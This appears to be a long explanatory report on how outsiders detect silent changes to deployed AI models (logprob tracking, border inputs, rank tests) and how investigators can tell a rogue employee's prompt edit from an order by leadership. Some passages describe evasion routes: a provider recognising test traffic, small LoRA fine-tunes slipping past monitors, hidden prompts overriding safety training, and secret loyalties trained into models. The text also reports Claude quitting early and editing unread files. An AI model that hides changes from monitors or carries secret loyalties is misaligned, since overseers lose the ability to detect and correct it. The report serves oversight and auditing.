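Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's computer, and one heavy user drew on these logs for an unusually detailed audit. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1, 2026. benvanik posted it on GitHub with a note that Claude had produced it from the data. InfoQ credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo.

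| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Files read for each file edited | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

The audit blamed a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, which Anthropic rolled out between March 5 and 12. With the reasoning hidden, the audit estimated the length of each block of reasoning from the length of the signature stored with it. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.97 in 7,146 earlier blocks that still had their text. By this estimate, the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February.

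Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change" that did not affect how much Claude thought. The audit's own figures support him, because most of the decline came before Anthropic hid any reasoning. They fit Anthropic's full account less well, because the earliest of the three changes it later acknowledged dates from March 4, and reads per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the first week of February to 2.8 by the middle of that month. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the new model may explain some of that drop. In another thread, a commenter took Cherny to be describing a separate bug, in which Claude sometimes gave itself too little time to think.

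The audit's comparison is also weaker than its size suggests. Judging from its percentages, the good period had only about 1,200 edits, against about 15,000 in the bad one. The user had meanwhile gone from running one to three sessions at a time to five to ten or more, across ten projects, and harder or less closely supervised work could change the same measures. The audit also counts 173 interventions after March 8, and none before, by a script that stopped Claude from quitting early. That count is close to meaningless because the user wrote the script in response to the bad behavior.

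Even so, the complaint was largely right. Of the changes Anthropic later confirmed, two had cut or erased Claude's reasoning. The company thanked users whose feedback or specific, reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the problems. Users can detect a real problem from their records well before they can identify its cause.

### Are two sets of answers from the same model?

A customer could avoid the problem of changing workloads by sending the same questions every time. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend that companies building on a model write down how it is allowed to behave, test it in the areas where failure would do the most harm, and block any update that falls short. This protects a customer who knows what matters to it, but it is an expensive way to watch for changes in general. DailyBench, a public attempt to run a set of benchmarks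 on five models four times a day, cost about $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

Outside testers can use a two-sample test to look for changes in a model. They collect answers from the model in two periods and estimate how likely a difference at least as large as the one they observe would be if the model had not changed. Some difference is normal because chatbots choose their words partly at random.

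Suppose Grok criticizes Musk in 60% of its answers to a question one week and in 40% the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 100 answers from each week. Detecting a drop from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 from each week. A reporter who types in a few questions, as The Decoder's did in April 2025, can therefore notice softer answers but can't be sure that the model's behavior has changed.

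### Log-probability tracking

The probabilities behind an answer are much more informative than the answer itself. Some APIs return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A probability of 50%, for example, has a logprob of −0.69. Logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that reruns of an approved model do, so the tester still needs statistics to tell whether the model has changed.

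Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a very cheap test:

1. Send the API the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logprobs it returns. Do this ten times.
2. Repeat the ten requests later.
3. For each token that appears in the results, average its logprob over the first ten requests and over the second ten. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest logprob in that reply.
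4. Take the average size of the differences.

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here a and b are a token's average logprobs in the first and second batch, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.20 and −2.50 on Monday, and −0.62, −1.10 and −2.58 on Friday. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, so their mean, S, is 0.10.

A permutation test then shows whether 0.10 is large. The tester randomly splits all 20 replies into two groups of ten and calculates S again. After 1,000 such splits, the tester counts how often the groups differed by at least 0.10. If only 12 of the 1,000 did, the p-value is 0.012, and a difference that large would be rare if the day had no effect.

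Chauvin and colleagues measured how well this works by altering five open models in 58 ways each. They fine-tuned the models, added random noise to their weights or deleted some weights. They compared their test with two others. One scores the model on 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark, and the other, called Model Equality Testing, compares the text of longer answers.

| Method | Average AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
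|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

AUC measures how well a test separates changed models from unchanged ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen result from a changed model has a higher score than a randomly chosen result from an unchanged one. A test that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has 1. The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in accuracy between them is uncertain, but their costs clearly differ, by a factor of more than 2,000.

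A good AUC is not enough for continuous monitoring, because most hourly tests will be run on an unchanged model. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a year of hourly tests would produce about 440 false alarms per model.

Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule when they monitored 189 live endpoints (models as served by particular companies) every hour for more than four months. They reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The difference between Monday and Friday in the example would be far too small to report. An S of 1.0 means, roughly, that a typical token became 2.7 times more or less likely, so the live results probably leave out many smaller changes.

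Even with this rule, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, and xAI's 14 had one. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable because anyone can download the original. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

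### Tests for APIs that return only text

If a model's weights are public, a tester can compare an API with a private copy of the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary prompts to the API once each and to their own copy 100 times each. They score every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens its tokens fall, then rank the API's answer among the copy's 100 answers to the same prompt. If 37 of the copy's answers score lower, the API's answer has a rank of 0.37.

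If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Having too many near one end suggests the models differ. The prompts look like normal traffic, so a dishonest company would have trouble recognizing the test and answering it with the genuine model. A stream of requests containing only the letter "x" is much easier to recognize.

Zhu and colleagues measured statistical power, the chance that the test detects a real substitution, and averaged it over cases in which a company swapped anything from none to all of the answers. They also call this average an AUC, but it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden system prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and 0.39 to 0.64 for copies rounded to 4 bits. For copies rounded to 8 bits, it was about 0.05 for two of the three models, no better than the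 rate of false alarms.

The test can't check Grok, ChatGPT or Claude this way, because nobody outside those companies has a reference copy of their current models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that needs neither a copy nor logprobs. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but with a border input it switches between the two. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie.

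One method detects changes using only a model's text replies. The tester sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that get different replies, a sign that the model is nearly tied between two tokens. Later checks send five of these prompts three times each. A prompt that is still tied will give three matching replies a quarter of the time, so the chance that all five do is only about 0.1%. Three matching replies for every prompt are therefore good evidence of a change. In tests on altered open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method scored 0.61 at that price and came close to 0.9 only at about $67 a year.

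The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 live endpoints they searched. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that one occurred when the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Changelog entries suggest a cause for two of the other changes, and the remaining five are unexplained.

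*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) tests every model with the same prompts and adds up evidence over time, using statistics that stay valid however often the tester checks the results. This directly addresses the 440 false alarms. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) offers a low-cost test for relays, which are services that pass customers' requests on to another company's model.

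### Changes the tests would miss

Logprob tracking works only where the API returns logprobs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Companies can also unintentionally make testing harder. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there.

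Contracts are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that either ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it. xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among those that restrict competing uses. A researcher who tests a model to learn whether it changed probably faces little risk in practice, but a company could use such a clause to cut off a critic's access.

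Small fine-tunes are difficult to detect, especially those made with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In one Qwen model, a single step of LoRA training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Every method Chauvin and colleagues compared had trouble detecting such changes. A company could use LoRA to give a model a mild political slant.

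A change can also be large but affect only some prompts. Sending "x" to Fable 5 every hour would not have triggered the hidden safeguard that weakened its answers on frontier AI work. Testers have to ask about the affected subject, and they know which one to ask about only if they already suspect a change.

The most serious gap in outside monitoring is that tests of an API can miss changes to the product most people use. The company writes its chatbot's system prompt, but API customers usually write their own. Chauvin and colleagues mention the Grok incidents as a reason for monitoring, but the May 2025 edit was to the system prompt of the bot on X, so hourly requests to xAI's API could have returned identical logprobs throughout the "white genocide" replies. API monitoring could also have missed the three changes Anthropic made to Claude Code in the spring of 2026, which did not affect the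 API.

### From a detected change to its cause

Outsiders can sometimes narrow down which part of a deployed system changed. If a chatbot's answers shift while the API's stay the same, the cause is probably a change to the system prompt, filters, routing or other software around the model. This inference assumes that the chatbot and the API use the same checkpoint. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies offering both revealed which dated version ran the chatbot.

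Regular testing can also help show when a model changed. Anyone who had asked @grok the same question every hour in mid-May 2025 could have checked the time xAI gave for the edit and recorded when the answers changed back.

A statistical test cannot identify who made a change. A shift in the logprobs from xAI's API would look the same whether an engineer had acted alone, a manager had ordered the edit, or an attacker had used a stolen password. Edits published on GitHub help outsiders only a little more. The Times noticed that some of xAI's changes to Grok followed complaints from Musk, which suggests a motive. But when Hansen identified the July edit, Quiroz-Gutierrez still said it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

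## Telling a rogue employee from an order by leadership

Outsiders can learn from regular tests and published edits that a chatbot changed, and sometimes when. They usually depend on the company to learn why, and it may say that an employee made the change without authorization. That explanation can be true and still leave out whether someone senior asked for the change.

Two facts matter: who wanted the change, and whether it went through the approval process. Combining them gives four cases.

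| | Through the approval process | Around the approval process |
|---|---|---|
| **An employee wanted it** | An ordinary proposal, good or bad | A rogue employee |
| **A leader wanted it** | A recorded decision by leadership | Management override |

An employee's proposal that passes review may be an honest mistake, like the line that limited the length of Claude Code's answers, or a malicious edit with a convincing justification. Either way, the company's reviewers accepted it, so the company cannot fairly put all the blame on the employee. A decision that leaders put through the process is easiest to investigate, because their names are in the record.

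When a change bypasses the review process, it is hard to tell whether an employee acted alone or on an order from leadership. Suppose the owner of an AI company phones an engineer and asks her to add a line to the system prompt. She has emergency access, so she edits the live file without opening a ticket, the record that normally starts a review. The log shows her account, the time, the new wording and no approval, just as it would if the line had been her own idea.

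If a leader ordered a prompt change and nobody recorded the permission, the company could accurately announce that someone had bypassed review and modified the prompt without authorization. xAI's May 2025 statement is equally consistent with a rogue employee and an order from leadership.

Some changes fit neither case. An employee may guess what the owner would like and do it unasked, leaving no order for an investigator to find. If the owner instructs an AI agent instead, there is an order, but no engineer can testify about it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a chief executive could direct AI workers to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models without any other person knowing. The instructions people give to agents would then be the main evidence, so a company should log them as carefully as the changes.

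### Management override

In management override, senior people bypass controls that bind everyone else, or order others to bypass them. Financial auditors have the most experience with it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, points out that managers can direct employees to commit fraud or ask for their help, even when the controls they bypass otherwise appear to work.

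The international equivalent, IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. It explains that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by employees, because managers can often manipulate the records. It therefore requires auditors to treat management override of controls as a fraud risk at every company, whatever they think of its managers. An investigator of an AI incident could adopt the same rule, so that checking whether the owner gave an order would be routine and not an accusation.

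Auditors respond to the risk with three tests:

- They examine entries in the company's books for warning signs, such as an author who does not normally make entries, a missing explanation, or a date after the books closed.
- They compare managers' past estimates with what actually happened, to see whether the errors lean in one direction.
- They ask what business purpose each large, unusual transaction served, and whether anyone approved it under the company's own rules.

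All three would work on a change log. An edit made at an odd hour, with no reason given, by someone who rarely touches the prompt deserves a closer look. The IAASB also requires evidence that the auditor has the complete set of entries, which for a model would mean comparing the log with the prompts and checkpoints the servers actually loaded. It tells auditors to make some checks unpredictable, and to ask the staff who process entries whether they have seen anything inappropriate, since an engineer who would never volunteer a report about the owner might still answer a direct question.

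Checking whether a company's errors tend to favor its owner is the least obvious test and perhaps the most useful. Suppose a company has explained six bad changes as accidents, and all six favored its owner. If accidents were equally likely to help or hurt the owner, the chance of all six helping would be 1 in 64. The investigator would need to take the list of accidents from the company's own records, because journalists may be quicker to report the ones that look suspicious.

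These tests can fail. The PCAOB warns that people who collude can give an auditor consistent but false explanations, and that audits rarely involve authenticating documents. An ordinary audit would also not look for a slanted system prompt, because the standards cover financial statements, which such a prompt would seldom affect.

Auditors also need someone to report their findings to. The PCAOB instructs them to report fraud by senior management directly to the audit committee, a group of directors. The IAASB similarly instructs them to report suspicions about management to the people who oversee it, except in companies where all the overseers are also managers. An AI company whose founder can replace the directors may be close to that exception in practice, even though it has a board.

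### Volkswagen and Wells Fargo

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars in the United States contained software that recognized emissions tests. The cars ran cleanly during a test and polluted far more on the road. On October 8 Michael Horn, head of the company's American business, testified under oath to a House subcommittee. According to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress, he said that the company took full responsibility, that its investigation was only beginning, and that he had learned of the software around September 3. When the chairman raised press reports that Volkswagen's new chief executive had said only a few people were involved, Horn would not discuss them.

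The Washington Times (2015) reported that Horn repeatedly insisted the cheating was not a corporate decision. Representative Chris Collins replied that responsibility went much higher and that he could not believe a "couple of rogue software engineers" had done it.

The official account supported Collins in January 2017, when Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and a grand jury indicted six executives and employees. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, engineers disagreed about the project at a meeting led by Jens Hadler, then head of engine development, who authorized it knowing that the cars could pass U.S. emissions tests only by cheating. In 2012 engineers explained the software to two more managers, who each encouraged them to keep hiding it.

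The charges against the six were accusations, but Volkswagen itself pleaded guilty to three felonies over what the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* calls a "decade-long scheme". One was obstruction of justice, for destroying documents. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud.

Volkswagen's early story blaming engineers was partly true, since engineers did write the software, but it left out the meeting where a manager approved the plan and the managers who later learned of it. An investigator who read just the code would not have found those managers. Volkswagen also gave a false reason for a 2014 software update, saying it improved durability and emissions when it actually made the cars better at recognizing a test. After university researchers published the mismatch between road and laboratory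 results that March, Volkswagen's staff gave regulators innocent technical explanations for more than 18 months.

The case is a good reason to distrust a company's first account of who was responsible. It is weaker evidence about who was behind any particular prompt edit, because a scheme that ran for almost ten years across several engine designs needed many people, while one person can add a sentence to a prompt in a minute.

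Leaders can cause rule-breaking without ordering it, as happened at Wells Fargo. In September 2016 regulators announced $185 million in penalties against the bank because employees had opened accounts customers had not requested. The bank had fired about 5,300 people over the practice. In a 2020 settlement with the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, it agreed to pay $3 billion and admitted that between 2002 and 2016 it had pressed employees to meet unrealistic sales goals, which led thousands of them to open accounts or sell products by deceit or without consent. Senior leaders of the division involved had known about the misconduct and had not done enough to stop it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, banned the former chief executive, John Stumpf, from the industry.

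The bank employees who opened fake accounts had broken the bank's written rules, and a search for an order to open them would probably have found none. Something similar could happen at an AI company whose owner complains every week that the chatbot is biased. Staff who quietly edit the prompt to stop the complaints would be acting outside the change control process, and the owner could truthfully deny having asked them to. Investigators should therefore ask what pressure an employee was under, as well as who gave instructions.

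### Evidence that separates the cases

An investigator with access to the company can look for several kinds of evidence. None is conclusive alone.

| Evidence | More likely if the employee acted alone | More likely if a leader gave an order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and call records | No contact with leaders about the subject | A call or message shortly before the edit | A spoken order may leave no trace |
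| Access requests | The employee used existing access or gave a pretext | Someone senior granted the access | Staff with emergency access need not ask |
| Who was told | Few colleagues or none | A manager or the colleagues on duty | A well-meaning employee may tell people too |
| Speed of reversal | Staff remove the edit as soon as they see it | Staff ask permission first | Bad publicity also makes leaders act quickly |
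| Discipline | The usual punishment for breaking the rule | Little punishment, or a generous departure | A company can punish someone who obeyed |
| Who gains | The employee, or nobody obvious | The leader | Employees may share the leader's views |

The most valuable records are those people created before they knew there would be a scandal, such as an engineer's request for access and a vice president's approval minutes later, because they weren't written for an investigator. Reversal and discipline come later, when the company may be thinking about how they will look. It may fire someone because that person was responsible or because it needed someone to blame.

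Outsiders mostly see the weaker evidence. If they were testing the chatbot, they can measure how long the company took to reverse the change, and they can ask who gained from it. They rarely learn whom the employee told, and privacy law or decency may keep the company from announcing a punishment.

A missing record can also be evidence. If the company keeps all staff messages for a year and those from the night of the change are gone, someone has to explain why. Volkswagen's destruction of documents was itself a crime.

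### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to combine evidence of this kind. It starts with the odds of one explanation against another and multiplies them each time new evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the employee acted alone ÷ chance if a leader ordered it)

In an invented example, a company's owner has campaigned against wind farms, and its chatbot starts criticizing them in conversations about cooking. The company says an employee edited the system prompt without authorization. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

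1. The investigator starts with even odds, 1 to 1, so the chance that the employee acted alone is 50%.
2. Someone skipped the review. An employee acting alone would do this 90% of the time, since a reviewer might refuse the edit. An ordered edit would skip review only 60% of the time, because a leader can also tell a reviewer to approve it. The odds become 1 × 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5, and the chance rises to 60%.
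3. The edit echoes the owner's known views. That would be true of 30% of edits by employees acting alone and 90% of ordered ones. The odds become 1.5 × 0.30 ÷ 0.90 = 0.5, and the chance falls to 33%.

The skipped review is only weak evidence for the company's account that the employee acted alone, because an edit ordered by leadership would often skip review too. The owner's apparent motive is stronger evidence for an order. But there is still a one-in-three chance that the employee acted alone, which is far too high to justify accusing the owner.

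The company's denial barely raises the chance that the employee acted alone. If the company would issue it in 95% of cases where the employee did and 85% of cases where the owner gave the order, that chance rises from 33% to only 36%.

The weakest assumption is the 30%. People often choose to work for an owner they admire, and an admirer who goes rogue will probably make an edit the owner would like. If 80% of rogue edits at this company would echo the owner's views, the third step barely changes the odds, and the chance that the employee acted alone ends at 57%. The starting odds matter as well:

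| Starting chance that the employee acted alone | Final chance if 30% of rogue edits echo the owner | Final chance if 80% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 57% |
| 80% | 67% | 84% |

Two reasonable people could look at the same public facts and put the probability that leadership ordered the change at 11% and 84%. Arguments about such incidents go roughly this way, and more commentary on the owner's opinions will not settle them.

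One internal record could bring people who disagree about admirers close to agreement. Suppose the access log shows that an executive gave the employee access to the live prompt an hour before the edit. If this would happen in 5% of cases where the employee acted alone and 50% of cases where leadership ordered the edit, a 33% estimate that the employee acted alone falls to 5%, and a 57% estimate falls to 12%.

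Finding no such record makes the company's account more likely, but how much more depends on how often the owner's orders leave a trace. With the same figures, an empty search raises the probability of the company's account from 33% to 49%. If the owner always gives orders in person, so that only 10% of them leave a trace, the probability rises to only about 35%.

The arithmetic also treats the pieces of evidence as independent under either explanation, which is doubtful here. An admirer who expects colleagues to object to an edit about wind farms has an extra reason to skip the review. The method is best used to show which facts would change people's minds, and the final percentage deserves little weight.

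### Controls that bind executives

Banerjee and Aarne argue that ordinary restraints are weaker on executives than on other insiders. Executives can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that might catch them. Junior engineers are still dangerous because they handle the training data and weights directly and attract less attention.

Anthropic recommends that the industry restrict staff "up to and including the company's CEO" once AI can automate research or greatly speed it up, though it does not promise to do so alone. Under this recommendation, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even insiders with the most access could not use its AI to cause a catastrophe, including by modifying models without authorization. The recommendation concerns only catastrophes, so it would not cover an executive who wanted a chatbot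 to flatter a politician.

A company could still apply the idea to everyday changes. No executive would have standing access to the live prompt or the weights, or the power to grant it to anyone. An executive who wanted a change would request it in the log under their own name, and staff would build and test it like any other. An emergency exception would need approval from someone the executive does not manage. These rules would take very little of executives' time, since most of them have no reason to edit a prompt file.

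Davidson and colleagues want security that holds against the most senior insiders, and they propose similar measures for training. Different teams would write the rules for the model's behavior, turn them into training data and train the model, so that nobody controls every stage. Several people would review all the code, although Davidson and colleagues concede that two of them could conspire. The company would store hashes of the finished weights in several safe places.

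A leader can abolish controls as well as evade them. Davidson and colleagues accept this but give several reasons to build the controls anyway. A leader cannot unilaterally change terms that the company has written into a contract with a government. Removing a control is harder to justify if it is already in place and barely slows researchers down. Many leaders might also abuse their position only if it were easy. The company should log the removal of any control, with a name and a date, so that a leader who removes one has a harder time blaming a rogue employee for what follows.

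Someone also has to enforce the rules against the people in charge, which is difficult for a reviewer whose boss is one of them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the scaling policy, make the final decision on the company's risk reports and then share it with the board. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report only when a major part of the argument for going ahead is that other companies' AI already creates similar risks.

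In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which drew on a Financial Times report, reported that OpenAI was dividing the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, the people who assess the models work within the ordinary management structure.

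A board cannot approve every prompt edit, but it could appoint a reviewer who may see every change, can go directly to a committee of directors, and cannot be dismissed by the chief executive without the committee's consent. The reviewer's independence depends on the committee's, so an owner who can replace the directors could also have the reviewer dismissed.

### Whistleblowers

When a leader orders a change by phone, the engineer who took the call may be the only witness, so it matters a great deal whether that engineer can safely report the order. The simplest protection is a required log field naming who requested the change, because an engineer who fills it in is following a rule, not informing on anyone.

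For cases where that fails, Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect people who report and update the board every quarter. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticizing a company, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

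These terms are fairly strong but have two gaps. The policy guarantees that complaints about the officer can go to a board member, but makes no matching provision for complaints about the chief executive. The channel is also for violations of the scaling policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, so an engineer who reported an executive's instruction to slant the model's politics might not be reporting a violation.

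Promises of protection are also hard to check from outside. Suppose an AI company fires a safety researcher who had been talking to an outside evaluator. The company says the researcher broke its rules on confidential information, and the researcher says the company wanted to silence a safety concern.

Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee can mishandle confidential information while raising a fair concern. Outsiders would need to know what the researcher shared, what the rules said, and how the company had treated other people who broke them. Without those facts, the dismissal would be weak evidence about the company's motives.

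Even if the company had acted fairly, an engineer deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a spoken order would probably remember the dismissal and hesitate. Companies could reduce this fear by writing down in advance which outside bodies staff may speak to, and about what, and by letting a board committee review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect.

### Whether owners may decide what the model says

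Someone has to choose how a commercial chatbot behaves, and the owner has a better claim to do so than an engineer. Banerjee and Aarne note that news networks already enforce a point of view through editorial policy, and social media companies do so through moderation. On this view, an owner who wants a chatbot to be more conservative or less polite is making a business decision, not overriding the company's internal rules, since the owner can rewrite them.

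The owner of a company has the power to decide how its model is changed. Approval rules need not take that power away, and most of the controls described here leave it alone. Reviewers can confirm that an instruction came from the owner without having to agree with it, as officers do when they verify a president's launch order. The rules can also require the owner's name on the decision. If an owner asks for a line in the prompt and the request is logged, customers, journalists and courts can judge it as the owner's product decision. If the owner gives the same order by phone and the company later blames an employee, the public is misled about who was responsible, and the employee may lose a career over it.

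An internal company record establishes who was responsible, but users won't learn from it that their chatbot has a slant. Publishing the prompt would give them more information, and people who think owners should be free to set a chatbot's views can consistently support this. Newspapers have a partial safeguard because readers usually know a paper's politics, and reporters who dislike an owner's instructions can argue, resign or talk to a rival paper. Banerjee and Aarne worry that autonomous AI systems could erase what remains of the difference between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. A model will normally just follow a new instruction, so the engineer who enters it may be the only person in a position to object.

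## Outside auditors and investigations after an incident

After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, xAI investigated itself and published its conclusions but not its evidence. An outside examiner could check such conclusions, but only with access to the company's records and permission to publish the result.

### Testing a claim of unauthorized modification

xAI's statement contained several claims, and each needs different evidence.

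| What xAI said | What an examiner would need |
|---|---|
| The edit happened at about 3:15 AM PST on May 14 | The change log, with hashes that outside witnesses already held, and the servers' records of which prompt they loaded |
| It told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic | The prompt before and after the edit, and the model that was live that day |
| It circumvented code review | Records showing which account and device made the edit, and who had granted that account access |
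| It was unauthorized | Messages and call records of the editor and of anyone who could have ordered the edit, and interviews with them |
| xAI investigated thoroughly | The investigators' instructions, notes and findings |

An examiner with the changed files could have Grok answer the same posts with the old prompt and the new one. If the off-topic replies appeared only with the new prompt, the edit caused them. The same test could help settle whether the edit also caused Grok's replies doubting the Holocaust, as xAI said it did.

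The examiner will find it much harder to establish whether anyone senior asked for the edit. The examiner has to choose whose messages to search, because the company can leave out its owner. The examiner may not have access to private phones, so interviews matter a great deal, and an engineer will speak more freely without a manager in the room. Many companies automatically delete chat messages after a set period, so the examiner should first ask the company to stop all deletion.

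A company may refuse some of these requests, sometimes for good reasons such as employees' privacy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do.

The examiner also needs freedom to publish, and the examiner and the company should agree on the terms of publication before the findings are known. An examiner who reports only to the company may satisfy its directors, but the public must still rely on the company's statements. A published report could give the role of the person who changed the model without naming them.

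### Juniper's "unauthorized code"

The best-known precedent comes from network security. On December 17, 2015, Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen firewalls. One flaw let an attacker log in as an administrator, and the other let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic on virtual private networks, the encrypted links that organizations use between offices. Juniper did not say who had added the code or how.

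Researchers began comparing the affected versions of ScreenOS with the repaired ones. Within days the security company Rapid7 published the password that opened the first back door. The back door's author had disguised the password as ordinary debugging text. Rapid7 could not find this back door in some of the versions Juniper had listed as affected, and Juniper narrowed its list.

The second flaw took longer to understand. ScreenOS relied on Dual EC, a random number generator that many cryptographers suspected the US National Security Agency had designed with a back door. Its output depends on a constant, and whoever chooses the constant can keep a secret number that lets them predict the output. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) found that someone had replaced Juniper's constant in versions released from 2012.

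They also found that the small "unauthorized" change, a new constant, would have been useless without code that Juniper had shipped as its own in a 2008 release. That release added Dual EC, and a bug in the same release exposed Dual EC's raw output, which a second generator was supposed to disguise. The release also lengthened a random value that the firewalls sent unencrypted, which gave an eavesdropper enough of that output to exploit.

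The researchers established all this from the product, without Juniper's records, but could not tell who had swapped the constant or whether anyone had made the 2008 changes with an attack in mind. In 2020 US lawmakers were still asking Juniper for the results of its investigation. Reuters reported that year that Juniper had told Congress an unnamed national government was responsible. In 2021 Bloomberg, citing people involved in the investigation and an internal document, attributed the change to hackers linked to the Chinese government.

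Juniper's customers had copies of its software, so anyone could study the old versions after the company replaced them. Grok's users had no copy of its prompt or weights, so they had only its replies once xAI removed the edit. An AI company would have to give an examiner its old prompts and checkpoints even to establish what had changed. Finding out who was responsible in the Juniper case took years and depended on insiders in both the company and the investigation.

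### SOC 2 and ISO 42001

Many AI companies pay outside auditors to check their controls, and business customers often ask for the results. The two most relevant are SOC 2 reports and ISO 42001 certificates.

An accounting firm issues a SOC 2 report under criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One criterion is that the company authorizes, documents, tests and approves changes to its software, infrastructure, data and procedures. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the company's controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically several months to a year.

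This is evidence that a change process exists and that staff usually follow it, but it is weak evidence about any single edit. An auditor who samples 40 of a year's 4,000 changes has a 1% chance of including a particular one. If the auditor draws the sample from the company's approval tickets, an edit that bypassed the process may not be among the 4,000. A more careful auditor starts with the changes on the live servers instead. The company also decides which products the report covers, so it can include its service for businesses and leave out a free chatbot.

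ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. A certifier checks that the organization assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, controls planned changes and reviews the consequences of unintended ones. The organization chooses its own controls and explains why it left out any on the standard's list. The certifier examines the management system, not the quality of individual prompts or models. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

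A company could hold both documents and still have an incident like xAI's. Afterwards, the documents would help an examiner by describing the process that someone was supposed to follow. Neither the accountant nor the certifier has any reason to ask whether the owner called an engineer to request a change.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want deeper audits, in which independent experts use confidential information to check AI companies' claims about safety and security. Their paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditors verify for themselves. Its several dozen coauthors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which do this kind of work and would probably do more of it if the proposal were adopted.

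| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through a programming interface, with filters on or off; an organization chart and written statements | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | That the areas they sample are typical and the company is not deceiving them |
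| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full workings of every model; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety and security | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
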